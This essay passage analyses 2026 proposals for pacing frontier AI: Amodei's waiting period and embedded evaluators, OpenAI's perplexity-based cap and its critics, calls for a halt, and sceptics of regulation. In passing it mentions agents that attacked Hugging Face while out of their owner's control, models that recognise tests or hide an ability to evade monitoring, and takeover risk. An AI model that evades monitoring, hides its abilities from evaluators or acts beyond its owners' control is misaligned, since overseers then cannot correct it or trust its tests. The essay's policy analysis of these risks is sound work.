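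The second step is coordination among democracies. Their frontier companies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would help where the law impedes this. In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, which for the United States means above all China. Amodei would keep export controls in place meanwhile. He did not insist on this order, and he expected some steps to be much harder than others. All three steps need the evaluators, because a promise to slow down means little if nobody outside the company can see what it is training.

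In November he turned the plan into an outline for American legislation with five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Parekh (2026) summarises all five in the newsletter article *AI* and reports that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

Under the first principle, a company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Gates's plan would require similar reporting, but it would require evaluations only before a model's release, which is too late to prevent failures during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

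The second principle is the most forceful. The government, or private testers it licenses, would test frontier models and could block both their release and their internal training. This is very close to the licensing system Altman described to the Senate in 2023. Its value would depend on details such as who chooses and pays the private testers, since a tester who relies on a company for repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

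The third principle would legally require every frontier company to have embedded evaluators, which Anthropic now has by choice. The fifth, pacing in a narrower sense than in the essay's title, would set capability thresholds. Parekh says these would block the training or deployment of any model whose safety and security have not improved to match its abilities. Regulators would then have to measure safety as well as capability. Safety is harder to measure because a model that behaves well in a test may be trustworthy or may have recognised that it was being tested.

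### The wait before a new model can help build the next

The fourth principle, the newest idea of the five, concerns recursive self-improvement (RSI), which Amodei treats as a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to make their chips calculate more efficiently and to write code that filters data, which worries few people. At the extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build another, with no human taking part or understanding the work. Amodei calls this "full RSI". He says AI cannot yet do it but may be able to soon, and he thinks any company would be unwise to allow it.

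Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes a legal waiting period "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). During that period, a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of later models. A qualified agency could make the period much longer. Anthropic's own voluntary waiting period is 14 days.

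The rule would slow companies only slightly when models improve gradually, but much more when a new model greatly speeds up research, which is the case Amodei fears. Suppose a research project would take a company 60 days with its older model and 40 with the new one. A 60-day wait to use the new model would delay the project by 20 days. If the new model were ten times as fast as the old one, the project would take 6 days, and the same wait would delay it by 54. A regulator would not need to predict which case was coming.

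Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants the race stopped altogether, scorned the voluntary version. He assumed that people would lose control after six more generations of models and calculated that a 14-day wait for each would gain 84 days. The same calculation with the proposed legal wait gives 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months, which overlaps with the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. But this counts every day of waiting as a day lost to research, although the company could keep working with its older models. Six generations is also only a guess. If two were left, the legal wait would gain six months at most.

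The rule would also need to distinguish work on capabilities from work on safety. Anthropic lets its staff use a new model for safety and security research during its own waiting period, and a law would presumably allow the same. But much engineering serves both purposes. For example, a model that finds errors in training code makes training both safer and faster. An embedded evaluator could judge such cases as they arose, which an official reading quarterly reports could hardly do.

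### State law and lawsuits

Companies that accept federal regulation often ask for something in return, such as protection from state laws, but Amodei mostly does not. He wrote that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In 2025 he publicly opposed an attempt to override state rules without a federal law to replace them.

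The words "primarily" and "most areas" allow for some preemption. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with Amodei in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He could accept national rules that override state ones on ordinary subjects such as deepfakes, content labels and child safety. For frontier safety, he would let the federal law override state rules only on exactly what it already covers.

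Amodei also wants to keep tort liability, the rule that lets injured people sue for compensation. A company would remain responsible for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, and obeying the AI statute would not by itself be a defense. But he disagrees with people who think liability would be enough without regulation. He is right about the worst cases. Courts act after the harm, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit deters too little.

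Both positions would cost Anthropic money. It would suit a large AI company to have one national standard and immunity for everyone who complied, but Amodei has rejected both. That counts against the suspicion that he only wants to look respectable without giving anything up, though such rules could still do more harm to smaller competitors.

### Musk, Hassabis and the employees

Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all agreed with the September essay within hours, according to Parekh. This was no great change for Musk, who had asked for oversight in 2014 and signed the pause letter in 2023. It was a larger step for Hassabis, because the extinction statement he signed in 2023 committed him to no particular control, whereas Amodei was asking companies to improve their models more slowly.

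Musk and Hassabis support pacing, but they endorsed only the September plan. Eleven weeks later, Amodei published the waiting period and the power to block internal training, and their earlier support does not show that they accept either. Musk's record is also a reason for caution about endorsements, since he founded his own AI company, xAI, in the same year that he signed the letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful models.

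Altman went a little further in September, telling the United Nations Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, Constantin reported. Constantin lists that speech and a July call by 1,134 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere among the forerunners of OpenAI's November proposal. In the week before Amodei's first essay, Anthropic employees warned that the present course of AI could end in human extinction, according to Puel.

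Employees have less power than chief executives to slow a company down, but their warnings are good evidence that the concern is sincere. They work with models the public has not seen, and a slowdown would hurt the firms that pay them. More than a thousand of them have protested, which is hard to explain as marketing.

### OpenAI's cap on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. They argue that AI should give people more power over their lives and leave them in control of the future, and they see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and they think every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

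Their first principle is a cap on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Most AI safety rules concern what a model might do wrong, such as helping a terrorist or escaping from its makers. This cap could apply even to a model that had done nothing wrong, on the grounds that people who depend on a vastly superior intelligence may stop making real decisions of their own.

Companies could loosen the cap as safety methods improved and as human abilities grew. If those abilities include what people can do with AI tools, each better tool raises the cap along with the technology it is supposed to restrain. Altman and Brockman leave society to decide how large a gap to permit between AI and human abilities.

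Their second principle would require a developer to show that it had sufficient safeguards before it passed each new capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible start because most other safeguards rely on monitoring. A company cannot correct behaviour it has not noticed, and an evaluator learns little from a model that can hide its reasoning.

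### How perplexity works

The companies need a way to measure capability before they can set thresholds. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist set out the case in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), eight days before the essay. Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards, and published OpenAI's own figures.

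A language model reads and writes text in tokens. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To measure perplexity, a tester takes a text that was not part of the training material and notes the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is:

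perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives the two tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16, the geometric mean is the square root of that, 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity instead, called loss, which is about 1.39 in this example. The two measures always rank models in the same order.

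Pachocki takes the score seriously because most of what a modern model can do depends on prediction. Developers first pretrain the model to predict an enormous body of text, and their later methods mostly harness the intelligence this produces. Predicting well often requires some understanding. For instance, following a mathematical proof helps in guessing its next line.

A limit on perplexity also has an advantage over a limit on computing power, which regulators have found easiest to measure. Developers keep learning to get more from the same computers, so a fixed limit on computing power restricts them less each year. A limit on perplexity applies to the resulting model, however little computing power went into it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment making this point by a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR,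 called perplexity "a natural metric to track" and to build limits around.

### Why two companies' scores do not compare

Perplexity is an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's software splits a passage into 25 tokens and its model scores a perplexity of 4, which means the model gave the whole passage a probability of 1 in 4²⁵. A rival's software splits the same passage into 20 longer tokens, and the rival's model gives the whole passage the same probability. The rival's perplexity is then 4^(25/20), or about 5.7, which looks clearly worse even though the two models predicted the passage equally well.

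A company near the cap would benefit from making its model look worse. It could switch to longer tokens and report a higher perplexity without weakening the model.

*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* sets out a method to correct for this. It multiplies the number of tokens by the logarithm of the perplexity to get a total for the whole text, then divides that total by a common token count. In the example, 20 times the logarithm of 5.7 is about 34.7. Dividing by 25 gives 1.39, the logarithm of 4, so the two models score the same.

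Differences in training data are harder to correct for. A model trained on many legal contracts will predict a new contract well, and one trained on the test text itself will predict it even better. Mowshowitz lists tokens, data and training methods as reasons that scores from different families of models can't be compared. A regulator would need test material that no developer had seen, and would have to keep replacing it. Mowshowitz would be content at first to compare each company's models with its own earlier ones, which at least shows how fast that company is progressing.

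Pachocki proposed common limits based on loss "and other measurements", rather than presenting the score as sufficient, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He described the publication as a step towards a shared scientific basis for pacing, and acknowledged that it gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI has admitted using only a small amount of held-out text (text kept out of training for use in tests). The small sample makes the published curve less certain. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI took the measurements, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

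### What a limit on perplexity would miss

The most serious weakness of a limit on perplexity is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as solving problems or writing code and is rewarded for success. Much recent progress came from this second stage. Mowshowitz observed that, by OpenAI's own figures, pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models improved enormously over that period, but little of that improvement would have counted towards a limit on perplexity. Pretraining has since started to improve quickly again.

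Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in reply on 4 December and explained why he would not rely on loss alone. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

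Kaplan also objected that a developer could easily evade the limit by adjusting its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as strong. He argued too that a limit on pretraining alone could make models more dangerous than no limit, because companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models with unintended aims. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises and has found evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

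In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to estimate how much a perplexity cap would slow AI progress. He compared open-weight reasoning models with similar perplexity but different release dates. Their capabilities improved about 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for the leading companies' closed models, which Ivanov was unsure about, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies under a cap would move staff and computers to the methods that remained legal, so the true slowdown would probably be smaller.

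*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that, even within pretraining, the more accurate model does not always get the better perplexity score, because perplexity also depends on confidence. For example, a model that predicts nine out of ten tokens correctly, giving each a probability of 0.99, but gives the tenth only 0.0001 has a perplexity of about 2.5. A less confident model that gets eight right at 0.7 each, and gives 0.2 to each of the two it misses, has a better perplexity of about 1.8, despite making twice as many mistakes.

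Kaplan would instead track loss alongside a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two are closer to the danger, since a model with an ordinary loss could still do great harm if it evaded monitoring. They are also harder to measure, and a model that can evade monitoring might well conceal that ability during the test.

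### Who would decide and who would enforce

The two proposals overlap more than their wording suggests. Amodei's fifth principle and OpenAI's second both make progress conditional on safeguards. The proposals differ most on who can enforce that condition on a company, and Gates's position on this is much closer to Amodei's.

| | Amodei | OpenAI | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Congress sets the rules, an agency can extend the waiting period, and states can add stricter laws | AI companies agree on common limits, and society decides how far AI may exceed people | Congress, with a central body in the executive branch |
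| Who enforces | Government or licensed testers, who can block releases and internal training | Nobody named | Federal regulators |
| What triggers a limit | The start of training or internal use, a large gain in capability, or safety that lags behind capability | Each capability threshold, the first of which depends on whether people can monitor models | The planned release of a sufficiently powerful model |

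As Constantin pointed out, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on technology and education, responded in a commentary under the same title, *People must remain in control of the future*, and called their essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

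OpenAI's lack of a figure is fairly easy to defend, because any figure it named now would be close to a guess. Scores from different companies are not yet comparable, and nobody knows which abilities will appear at which perplexity. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted where past capabilities would fall on OpenAI's graph. The perplexity scale also has no point that marks human ability, so even a perfect measurement would not show how far a model had surpassed people. A legislature that adopted Amodei's capability thresholds would face the same problem.

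The lack of an enforcer is much harder to excuse, because choosing one does not depend on any unsolved scientific question. Altman proposed one in 2023, a government agency that could grant and revoke licences. He and Brockman now describe an agreement among companies, which is self-regulation until somebody outside can compel them to obey. Each company would judge its own safeguards while its competitors waited to overtake it. In Altman's favour, he has asked governments to adopt common standards, and companies could begin such an agreement long before Congress passed a law.

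Downes goes too far if he means that the proposal has no content. Requiring a company to prove that people can still monitor its model before it builds a stronger one would be a real restriction if anyone enforced it, and Amodei's plan provides people who could. Embedded evaluators could measure perplexity themselves and notice if a company was making its scores look worse, and licensed testers could refuse permission to continue. Without these evaluators and testers, OpenAI could announce that its safeguards were sufficient and carry on, and no outsider would have the authority to stop it.

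## Technologists who want development halted

Some technologists object to Amodei's plan mainly because, even if strictly enforced, it would let companies keep building stronger models. They believe nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so building it more slowly only postpones the disaster. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* that David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, made this objection within days of Amodei's September essay. Some who want a halt would ban only superintelligence, while others would suspend AI research more generally until governments reach a deal.

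### The 2025 call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter of March 2023, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do the work safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in".

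Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a demand for adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers see a significant chance that it will cause human extinction. That fairly describes the first condition, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. It leaves out the second, under which the public could refuse superintelligence for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a wish to keep human work valuable.

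A legislature would have trouble turning the statement into law. The statement's preamble describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most" instead. A ban based on the announcement's definition would begin earlier, perhaps much earlier, because a model could outperform everyone at most tasks and still be poor at some. Neither text names a body to decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

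The signatories from technology include Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Virgin founder Richard Branson. Neither runs a frontier AI company, so they would lose little from a ban. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have more at stake, because their research made current AI possible. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that support crossed party lines, with the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon among the signatories.

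In a US poll the institute released with the statement, 64 percent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 73 percent wanted robust regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 percent who supported unregulated development, although many of the people he counted may want only ordinary rules. The 64 percent figure, which is still a clear majority, is the better measure of support for the ban.

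### What the signatories said in 2026

Hinton's warnings became more urgent in 2026. In October he told The Guardian that people were creating "alien beings" and had only a couple of years to adapt (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20 percent. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the figure "not grounded on science". Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing.

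His practical requests were milder than a ban. In October he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and to record failures. In November he told Channel 4 News that he doubted Anthropic's argument for carrying on in case China gets there first. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) placed him firmly among those who want to slow AI down quickly. A person can consistently want containment now and a ban on superintelligence later, but these requests would not by themselves stop any company from training a stronger model.

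In January Fortune (2026) described Bengio's more optimistic outlook in an article on LawZero, the organisation through which he researches safer kinds of AI. By 16 September he was saying that humanity was "losing control" and needed guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). A week later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he complained that the leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". These views are compatible, since he can believe both that a safe design exists and that the companies are not building it.

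On 8 October Bengio went further and urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he admitted that he had once played down the danger himself, believing whatever let him continue the work he loved. A mass departure would deprive the companies of scarce skills, but it would also remove the people most likely to object when something goes wrong, which would be a real loss if development continued without them.

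Wozniak made different complaints in March 2026, when he told Fox Business, "I am not a fan of AI." He said chatbots often failed to answer his questions directly and people were becoming dependent on them, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak is 'not a fan' of AI* (2026). A more capable chatbot might well answer him directly, so these remarks add little to the case for a halt.

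### The AI Futures Project's plan

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has the most detailed plan for what should happen during a halt. Its researchers want to delay superintelligence until the world is ready, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July, but do not expect to prevent it for ever. Their scenario, published that month, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments jointly delay it until 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, calls a joint regulatory regime with China the "linchpin" of the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

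On 1 December, the day after Amodei published his second essay, the group explained why it thought his proposals fell short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks safety research would need many years of slower development to make the risk from superintelligence very small. Companies hope to shorten this by having AI do much of the research, but he calls their plans "nebulous" and does not believe that a year or two would be enough even with AI's help.

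The American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown Lifland wants, so if the United States slowed down alone for that long, China would overtake it. He concludes that a safe outcome probably requires an international agreement. Since no such agreement exists, he wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. The pause would allow time for negotiations and show China that the United States was serious.

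If the first two claims are true, the need for an agreement follows fairly directly. The value of pausing before an agreement is less certain, because Chinese leaders might see the pause as a sign of good faith or as a chance to catch up.

Lifland would accept either the joint regime in the 2040 scenario or a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would hold superintelligence back until people can develop it safely. Its drafters admit that it would give up the American lead, could expose sensitive information during inspections, and would cost industry and financial markets money, but they still prefer it to a race.

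The fallback applies only if negotiations fail and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race regardless. The United States would then resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing to China, and would look for ways to slow China down. This is a large exception, which the 2025 statement lacks, and it means an American company might eventually build superintelligence without scientific consensus or public consent. Unless the talks succeed, the pause can last only about as long as the American lead, which Lifland considers short.

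### How much time a waiting period would gain

Lifland supports much of Amodei's plan, including risk assessments, compulsory testing and embedded evaluators. He also likes the proposed waiting period, but objects that it gains too little time. When he modelled its effect, he generously assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
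|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's voluntary rule | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, Amodei's proposed law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians have wide uncertainty. They are far below the 12 to 18 months that come from adding up six legal waits, and also below the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. On Lifland's figures, the waiting period Amodei proposes would not reach that goal without help from the rest of his plan.

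Amodei would get that help from his capability thresholds. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A regulator can count computers, but people will inevitably dispute whether a model is safe enough while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still let the government block models, because he trusts the companies even less to weigh public risks against their own benefits.

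### Häggström's car in the fog

Häggström argues that AI development should stop, not just slow down. He compares it to driving near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, in thick fog, with no idea where the edge is. He read Amodei's September essay as advice to slow to about 50. When Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, he decided that this reading had been too generous and that 85 was more accurate.

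Slowing down does help a driver who can see far enough ahead to brake, or who expects the fog to lift before she reaches the edge. Amodei is counting on both, since he expects his evaluators to notice danger in time and safety research to make the risks easier to see. The analogy therefore persuades only people who already doubt that either will happen soon enough. It also leaves out competitors, which a company has to consider if it stops while they continue.

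Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, no matter what competitors do, and he criticises Amodei for making the longer waits depend on rivals. Supporters call this view SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have defended it. Alexander has argued against it, despite his part in the 2040 plan.

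If Anthropic alone stopped developing AI, OpenAI and others would continue, so the direct delay might be small. Most of the benefit would have to come from raising awareness. Governments would find it harder to dismiss a leading company that gave up its main business because it thought the work was too dangerous than to dismiss another open letter. But the company would lose its influence over how the remaining companies build AI, and governments might not respond.

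### The replies from Amodei and Gates

Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what happens inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds. "With the right choices," he wrote of the risks in November, "we can make them very small." Carefully built AI could also help defend people against carelessly built or malicious AI.

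He also thinks delay would lead to avoidable deaths. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many people would die during a ten-year halt of diseases AI could have cured. Supporters of a halt have to show that the danger outweighs this loss, and those who put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more think it clearly does.

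Gates also wants the benefits of AI to continue, such as help for small hospitals and poor farmers. This is a weak objection to the 2025 statement, because its organisers want to keep AI tools for health, energy and education, and hospitals do not need superintelligence to read scans. The objection is stronger against Lifland's pause, which would also stop research on better models. Even then, hospitals and farmers could keep adopting existing models, and the 2040 scenario still involves major change, with only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

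### How long it takes to make very capable AI safe

Amodei and Lifland both think superintelligence could be catastrophic, and both want slower development. They disagree about how long it will take to make it safe. The United States might finish that work before losing its lead, without a halt, if a year or two is enough. But if the work takes many years, careful companies will run out of time unless their rivals stop too.

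The two estimates also use different standards. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk. Lifland wants high confidence that very little risk remains. Cutting a 20 percent chance of disaster to 5 percent would meet Amodei's standard but not Lifland's, so part of the disagreement is about how much danger is tolerable. In November Amodei made the stronger claim that the risks can become very small, but he gave no date for when that would happen.

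As evidence, Amodei says researchers can learn from the misbehaviour of current models, which they could not do in 2023. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with current systems in practice, but complains that Amodei mostly asserts the rest of his case instead of arguing for it. Success with models that people can still supervise is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about models beyond human supervision.

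Developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped create the method, described it as a temporary fix at a lecture in Toronto in November. The method rewards a model for answers that people like, which is different from giving it the aims its developers intended. It also needs people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Hinton compared supervising a superintelligence to asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult.

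Christiano told the same audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". If he is right, even Amodei's year or two would use up most of the time left. These are reasons to think the problem is hard, but they do not show how many years are needed. Nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence, so neither side can base an estimate on a past case.

The next generations of models could provide better evidence. If serious misbehaviour becomes rarer as models grow more capable, and evaluators can confirm that the models are not just hiding it, Amodei's estimate will look more plausible. If evaluators increasingly cannot tell whether models are hiding misbehaviour, the argument for stopping will be much stronger, though there may be less time left to act on it.

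## Leaders who would leave safety mainly to the companies

Amodei and the supporters of a halt disagree about how far to slow frontier development. Marc Andreessen, Jensen Huang, David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun doubt that anyone outside the companies should slow it at all. These five differ considerably over how real the danger is and what role government should play, so an answer to one often doesn't apply to the others.

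### Five different positions

Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), takes the most sweeping view. His fullest statement is still *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of nearly 7,000 words from June 2023. According to Shin (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. In a conversation about the essay, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), he argued that the free market should decide AI's future. At the time, most people knew AI as a chatbot, and companies did not yet let software agents work for hours on real networks.

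Huang runs Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and would lose sales in a slowdown. At a conference of the software company Salesforce on 15 September 2026, he said a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". He saw no need for new laws and called the choice between speed and safety false, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

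At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, senators questioned Huang about the smuggling of Nvidia's chips into China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he admitted that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that the task needs industry and government together. This is in tension with what he said in September. Nvidia has a compliance team but cannot control what buyers do with a chip after the sale, and AI developers have much the same problem with the people who use their models.

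Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, without asking for an approval system. By 17 October he was a little more flexible, writing that some ideas in a safety bill drafted by Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected to where the bill set its threshold, 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, because he expected it to catch most of Silicon Valley eventually. Huang, in September, had seen no need for any threshold.

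Zuckerberg published his fullest statement, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August 2026. It develops the idea of "personal superintelligence" from his July 2025 letter, in which he said he wanted to put superintelligence into every individual's hands (Shibu, 2025). Of the five, he comes closest to Amodei in describing the danger, since he fears that a single AI system could become more powerful than everyone else combined. Under his proposal, developers would give the government "training checkpoints", copies of a model saved partway through its training, and provide engineers to help secure critical systems. Officials would therefore see a model earlier than under Gates's plan, which only requires companies to share evaluations before release, but they would have no power to hold the model back.

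LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta for years before leaving at the end of 2025 to found his own company. His argument is mostly technical. He thinks the kind of AI that frightens people is a poor route to superintelligence, and he has long said that governments should regulate applications of AI but not research.

### Whether the fear is speculative

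Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe on the scale that Hinton or Christiano fears, so estimates of its likelihood rest on judgement. Huang made this complaint about Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent. Frightened voters may also demand laws that do more harm than the danger itself. In September, Sacks told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic."

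Andreessen goes further and treats the fear as a misunderstanding of what AI is. According to Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), a summary of his essay, he describes AI as mathematics and code that people own and control, no more likely than a toaster to become sentient. But his opponents' case does not depend on sentience, because a program can do harm by pursuing a goal effectively whether or not it feels anything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were also mathematics and code, and OpenAI owned them but for a time did not control them.

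Huang is right that Hinton's percentage isn't a measurement, but neither is a confident estimate near zero. The lack of a reliable figure is a poor reason to act as if the risk were small.

LeCun's doubts are more specific. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, learn mainly from text, and he argues that they lack the working model of the physical world that even animals use to predict what their actions will do. In 2024 he wrote that researchers needed at least a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat before they worried urgently about controlling AI much smarter than people. He still held this view in January 2026, when he told the Financial Times that large language models were a dead end as a route to superintelligence.

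The events of 2026 weakened LeCun's comparison with the cat, because language models broke into Hugging Face and sped up Anthropic's research. A system may understand furniture and gravity worse than an animal does and still be dangerous on a computer network. LeCun's narrower claim could still be true, because language models might stop improving well short of superintelligence. If so, people would have less reason to fear an AI takeover soon, but a terrorist using existing models, or a faulty agent built on one, could still do great damage.

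LeCun's company is trying to build the world models that he says today's systems lack. If it succeeds, he will lose one of his reasons for thinking superintelligence is distant. He expects such systems to be controllable because their designers would give them explicit objectives and guardrails, and the systems would choose only actions that satisfied both. But the designers would still have to write objectives that work in situations nobody foresaw, which is a large part of the alignment problem that worries Amodei.

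Zuckerberg applies the same optimism to jobs. He says that 90 percent of people farmed before the industrial revolution and that technology freed their descendants for other work. Gates rejects this kind of historical comparison, but Zuckerberg also argues that computing power will always be limited, so companies will save it for the most valuable inventions instead of using it for work that people already do.

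This argument holds only while computing is scarce. If an hour of computing can earn $1,000 in drug discovery, nobody will use it to replace a clerk who costs $20. But once companies have enough computing to pursue every invention worth more than $20 an hour, the next machine will compete with the clerk, whose pay can't stay far above what the machine costs. Gates's example of a $20 worker and a $10 robot describes that later stage.

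*Bill Gates and AI Turbulence*, a consultant's reply to Gates from Serious Insights, makes the related objection that he treats one possible future as settled. If electricity and chips stay scarce, for instance, his tax on tokens would raise the price of using AI, which poorer users already struggle to afford.

### What a year's delay costs

Andreessen compares AI to electricity and microchips and considers developing it a moral obligation, according to NAB Amplify, a broadcasting trade site. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, he wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". The wording is extreme, but the underlying point is serious, because people blame regulators for approving a harmful drug but rarely notice the patients who die waiting for a good one. Amodei partly agrees, saying that a long halt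 would lead to deaths.

A simple calculation shows when a delay is worth its cost. Suppose AI will bring a benefit worth B each year. Delaying it by a year loses about one year's benefit, or B. Suppose also that the year of safety work lowers the probability of a disaster by some amount, and that the disaster would cost L. The expected saving is that reduction multiplied by L. The delay therefore pays only if

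reduction in probability > B/L

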